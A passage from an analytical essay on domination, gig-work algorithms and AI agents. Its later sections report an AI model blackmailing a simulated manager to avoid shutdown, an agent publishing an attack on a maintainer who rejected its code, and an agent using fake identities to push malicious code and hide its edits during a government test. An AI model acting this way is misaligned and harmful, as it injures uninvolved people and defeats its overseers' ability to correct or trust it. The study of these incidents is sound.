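The companies do hold the kind of power that would justify caution. Rahman (2024), in *Inside the Invisible Cage*, quotes the terms of a platform he calls TalentFinder. The company reserves the right to remove feedback that, in its "sole judgment," negatively affects its marketplace, but says it has no obligation to do so. This clause strongly supports the view that owners are the real dominators, because the company may decide as it pleases whether a damaging review stays on a freelancer's record. Katalinić (2025), in a review of the same title, says the book draws on 118 interviews and participant observation.

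Other results are harder to explain by fear of the company. In one experiment by Goergen and colleagues, 2,370 people did the trait-ranking task with the same organisation, and only the judge varied. The median was 18 when the judge was an algorithm, 20 when it was a person, and 19 when a person made the final decision after an algorithm. People adapted to whoever they expected to read their answers, and giving a person the final decision reduced the effect without removing it. But the experiment doesn't show whose power they had in mind, since the researchers controlled the prize in every condition.

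The platform Rahman studied offers a rough comparison over time. The same company ran it before and after the new rating system, and presumably could suspend accounts throughout, yet freelancers changed their behaviour when the software changed. This supports the causal claim that how those in power respond to people shapes people's behaviour, even if the same party holds power throughout. The comparison is imperfect because a score that separates freelancers more sharply probably also gives the company more power over them.

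Silence is especially hard to interpret. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, attributes the scarcity of collective dissent in the gig economy partly to management by algorithm. A driver might keep quiet because he fears the company or the software. He might also see no point in complaining when nobody is there to listen, and would then stay silent even if there were no penalty.

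To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the company's access and the software's access independently. Suppose that a delivery firm asked couriers to comment on their pay and told each of them truthfully which of these arrangements applied:

- The software that assigns shifts reads the comments, but managers cannot.
- Managers read the comments, but the software does not.
- Both read them.
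- Neither reads them until the courier has left the firm.

If couriers are mainly wary of the company, they should soften their criticism wherever managers can read it, whether or not the software can. If they are wary of the software itself, they should soften it wherever the software reads it, even if no manager does. An anonymous survey beforehand would show what couriers as a group thought, providing a baseline as Goergen's group without an assessor did. Couriers who held back equally under all four arrangements would probably be doing so from habit or because they expected nothing to change.

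On freelance platforms, people also adapt to their clients. GigStars gives clients 14 days after a contract ends to leave a rating. Researchers with access to messages could compare how freelancers write to a client during those two weeks and afterwards. If freelancers became less friendly once the client could no longer affect their score, the rating system would be a likely reason for their earlier warmth. Steady friendliness would suggest good manners or a hope of more work.

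The experiment with the couriers would be hard to run because the couriers would have to believe what the firm told them. If they suspected that someone in the office could read the comments anyway, the first arrangement would feel like the third, and the researchers would mistake fear of the managers for fear of the software.

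## Reports of AI agents acting against particular people

The software that scored freelancers and job applicants applied the same rules to everyone. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, an AI agent instead acted against one particular person, using what it had found out about them. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, so it can work through many steps without asking anyone. Pettit's "agent" is a broader term that also covers people and councils. Researchers staged the first case. In the second, in February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer. In the third, that July, an agent tried to deceive another volunteer programmer during a government test.

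### A threat to an invented manager

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests of 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Decoder reports that each model handled email for a simulated company, with access to sensitive data and nobody checking what it sent. In one scenario the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown, although nobody had prompted it to behave maliciously.

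Other leading models did the same, and VentureBeat gives blackmail rates of 65 to 96 percent for models from the major companies in scenarios that included a conflict of goals. The researchers argued that this consistency points to a risk in agents generally, not to one company's mistake. The results are fair evidence that the ability is common, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent in a real office would threaten someone, because every model faced the same narrow situation. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic emphasised that the tests limited the models' choices to force them to act in certain ways, and the researchers said that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests. An office agent could usually do something else, such as ask the manager's colleagues to reconsider.

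The content of the threat matters more here than how often models made it. To make it, a model had to work out that the manager wanted to keep the affair secret and might call off the shutdown to do so. The scenario supplied the facts, but the model connected them and acted on the result, which models often failed to do in the games and in SimpleToM. The threat also put the manager in the courier's position, but with more extreme odds. He was almost certain to face a penalty if he went ahead with the shutdown and much less likely to face one if he gave in. In Pettit's terms this is interference, because he could no longer both shut the agent down and keep his secret.

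### A rejected contribution

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept into Matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The account ran on OpenClaw, new software that lets people give a language model its own accounts and leave it running. In a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had reserved this task for beginners. He had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself, so that somebody new could learn from it. The project also requires a human to be involved in new contributions, so he closed the request.

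The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. According to the newsletter article *When Bots Byte Back*, the agent had researched Shambaugh's coding history and personal information, and the post accused him of insecurity and ego-driven gatekeeping and speculated about his psychological motives. The post was about 1,100 words long. The agent later published an apology and continued to propose changes to other projects.

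Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want." According to The Decoder, the operator claims not to have commissioned the attack or read it before publication. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. The statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond," but the operator probably left out a "not," since the clause stands between two denials.

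The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let anyone intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator says they don't know when the line about standing down was added. The belligerence may therefore have come partly from the operator and partly from the agent's own changes.

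People still dispute how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He points to the speed of the work, its factual errors and a style very unlike the operator's. He also cites the account's activity log, which shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. But the log mainly shows that software was doing the work. The operator could have sent one short instruction in the seventh hour, and nobody outside has seen the messages. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) made the same objection, writing that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. The AI Incident Database's heading states only that the agent "allegedly"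 published the post.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to victims whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent acted alone, since either way attacking someone at length now takes little effort. But the difference matters for judging whether the agent was strategically responsive. If the operator ordered the attack, then the operator noticed the rejection and chose to punish it, and the agent was a tool. Even if the agent acted alone, the post is poor evidence that it could read attitudes. Shambaugh was applying a written policy, but the agent attributed his decision to insecurity, probably wrongly, and treated him worse because of it, as a suspicious manager might.

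### False identities in a government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

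In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers, created false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

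Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, reports that the agent signed one message in Danish to be more convincing to a maintainer who spoke the language. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report, in which the agent plans to comment under a second identity so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated." The agent chose its actions according to what it expected a reader to believe. No experimenter had told it what the reader thought, though models in the games usually needed that help.

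The person who objected was a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he didn't know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion after replies from two accounts. He then tested the code safely and confirmed that it was malicious.

It is less clear whether the agent treated the maintainer as a person. In its reasoning it had called the people it was targeting "personas," as if they were part of the exercise. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run with simulated responses. They started from the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was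 a real human with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

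Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours finishing tasks causes it, though they admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, and three other models did so 0 to 13 percent of the time (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

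These findings complicate Pettit's requirement that a dominator know of its power. If the model really took the maintainer for a simulated character, it did not know that it could interfere with anybody. If the requirement is only that this information be available to guide the model's actions, then in the replays it was available but did not guide them. A model's statements about its beliefs can't establish what it knew. After investigating its own similar incidents, Anthropic (2026) concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

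Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar route through an uninvolved third party. This is how often each tried to deliver malicious code to that party:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
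| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look much safer, but they also suspected far more often that their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) was being tested, and they may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite doubt. In 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought they were real. Repeating Anthropic's office test with today's models would run into both problems. The scenarios also measure willingness to harm an outsider who is in the way, and a model can harm someone without reacting to anything that person says or feels.

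### What each agent could do with what it knew

The four abilities behind strategic responsiveness appear unevenly across the cases.

| Ability | Simulated office | Matplotlib | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting conduct | Yes, the planned shutdown | Yes, the rejection | Yes, the public objection |
| Inferring attitude | Yes, from facts in the scenario | Attributed a motive, probably wrongly | Yes, judging what readers would find convincing |
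| Changing treatment | Yes, by a threat | Yes, unless the operator ordered the attack | Yes, by adapting its deception |
| Being known to do so | Yes, through the threat itself | Yes, the agent linked to the attack | No, it posed as several humans |

The AISI case differs from the others in a way the table only partly captures. Mythos 5 adapted to people to win their trust, and it did not penalise the maintainer for refusing. Its method also depended on people not realising an AI was responding to them, so they could not adjust to it in advance. The student weighed the accounts' arguments as he would those of other programmers. He may have felt outnumbered, but he had no reason to fear or flatter a machine he did not know was there. A system can therefore be very good at reading people without producing the self-censorship that republicans describe.

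### Lasting power or a passing opportunity

The simulated manager comes closer than anyone else in these cases to being dominated in Pettit's sense. Once the agent had read about the affair, it could make a new demand every week, and nobody in the company checked its messages. It would keep this hold over him until the affair came out or he told his wife himself. But he could also shut the agent down, and its threat was an attempt to take that power away from him. An agent that read a whole firm's email for years would have a stronger hold, because it would keep learning new secrets.

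Shambaugh had more control over the agent's work than the agent had over his. The agent needed his approval and couldn't get it, but it could damage his reputation, and to some extent it did. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had read its post before his. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he expected that a human who found the post would be confused but would ask him about it, and he then wondered about other agents. Within days, the news site Ars Technica published quotations from him that an AI tool had invented, as the site later admitted.

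The post may trouble Shambaugh for years, but that lasting harm did not give the agent lasting power over him. Anyone with an anonymous account can publish an attack, and the usual check is that the victim can find out who did it and sue or complain. Shambaugh points out that nobody could trace this agent to an owner. While it kept running and its owner stayed hidden, its instructions or a new rejection could have prompted it to write a second post, and he could have done little about it. This gave it real but narrow power over him, which ended when the account went quiet shortly after the operator came forward. The operator could have ended it on the first day, and so had more control over the situation than the agent did.

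Mythos 5 had only an opportunity, because the maintainer could reject its code, and he did. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of its first alert. If the maintainer had approved the code, the agent might have gained control over machines that were not part of the test, and AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Stopping a run also does not remove everything it has set up. One agent left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used those accounts.

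When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. The other five models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity more than restraint. A delivery firm that lets an agent assign shifts has already removed the practical obstacles to treating a courier worse, so an agent that behaved well only because it was blocked would be a poor choice for the job.

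### Whether anyone else had reason to be careful

Other maintainers can read about what happened to Shambaugh, and the courier's model suggests that a small increase in the risk of attack might be enough to influence them. Suppose a maintainer thinks that a public attack would be as bad for her as losing 2,000 euros, and that rejecting a poor contribution is worth 10 euros to her. She then does better to accept it if rejecting it would raise her chance of being attacked by more than half a percentage point. She cannot work out whether the true figure is above or below that from one known attack among an unknown number of rejections. On a busy evening, she might well accept the contribution.

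Shambaugh's follow-up posts mention no maintainer who accepted an agent's code out of fear. He did not give in himself, and as far as he knew, MJ Rathbun attacked nobody else. Since projects like Matplotlib record their decisions in public, researchers could check whether maintainers became slower to reject agents' contributions after February 2026. They would have to account for the rapid growth in such contributions. Actuarial Review, a magazine that volunteers write for other actuaries, supposed that if agents started writing its articles, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the agents' creators. If so, actuaries would have less need to be careful around them, because someone would be held responsible for what the agents did.

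AISI's case calls for a different kind of caution. AISI advises organisations to check outside code more carefully, and a maintainer who follows this advice will be more suspicious of strangers and perhaps ruder to them. This caution protects people from deception, but it is unlike the deference an employee shows a boss.

The manager in the test was simulated, but employees at a real firm that gives an agent access to everyone's email might still learn from it, and they would have reason to keep private matters out of their messages. Being polite to the agent instead would not protect them. The agent threatened the manager because he was about to shut it down and it had something to use against him, and neither fact depended on how he had spoken to it.
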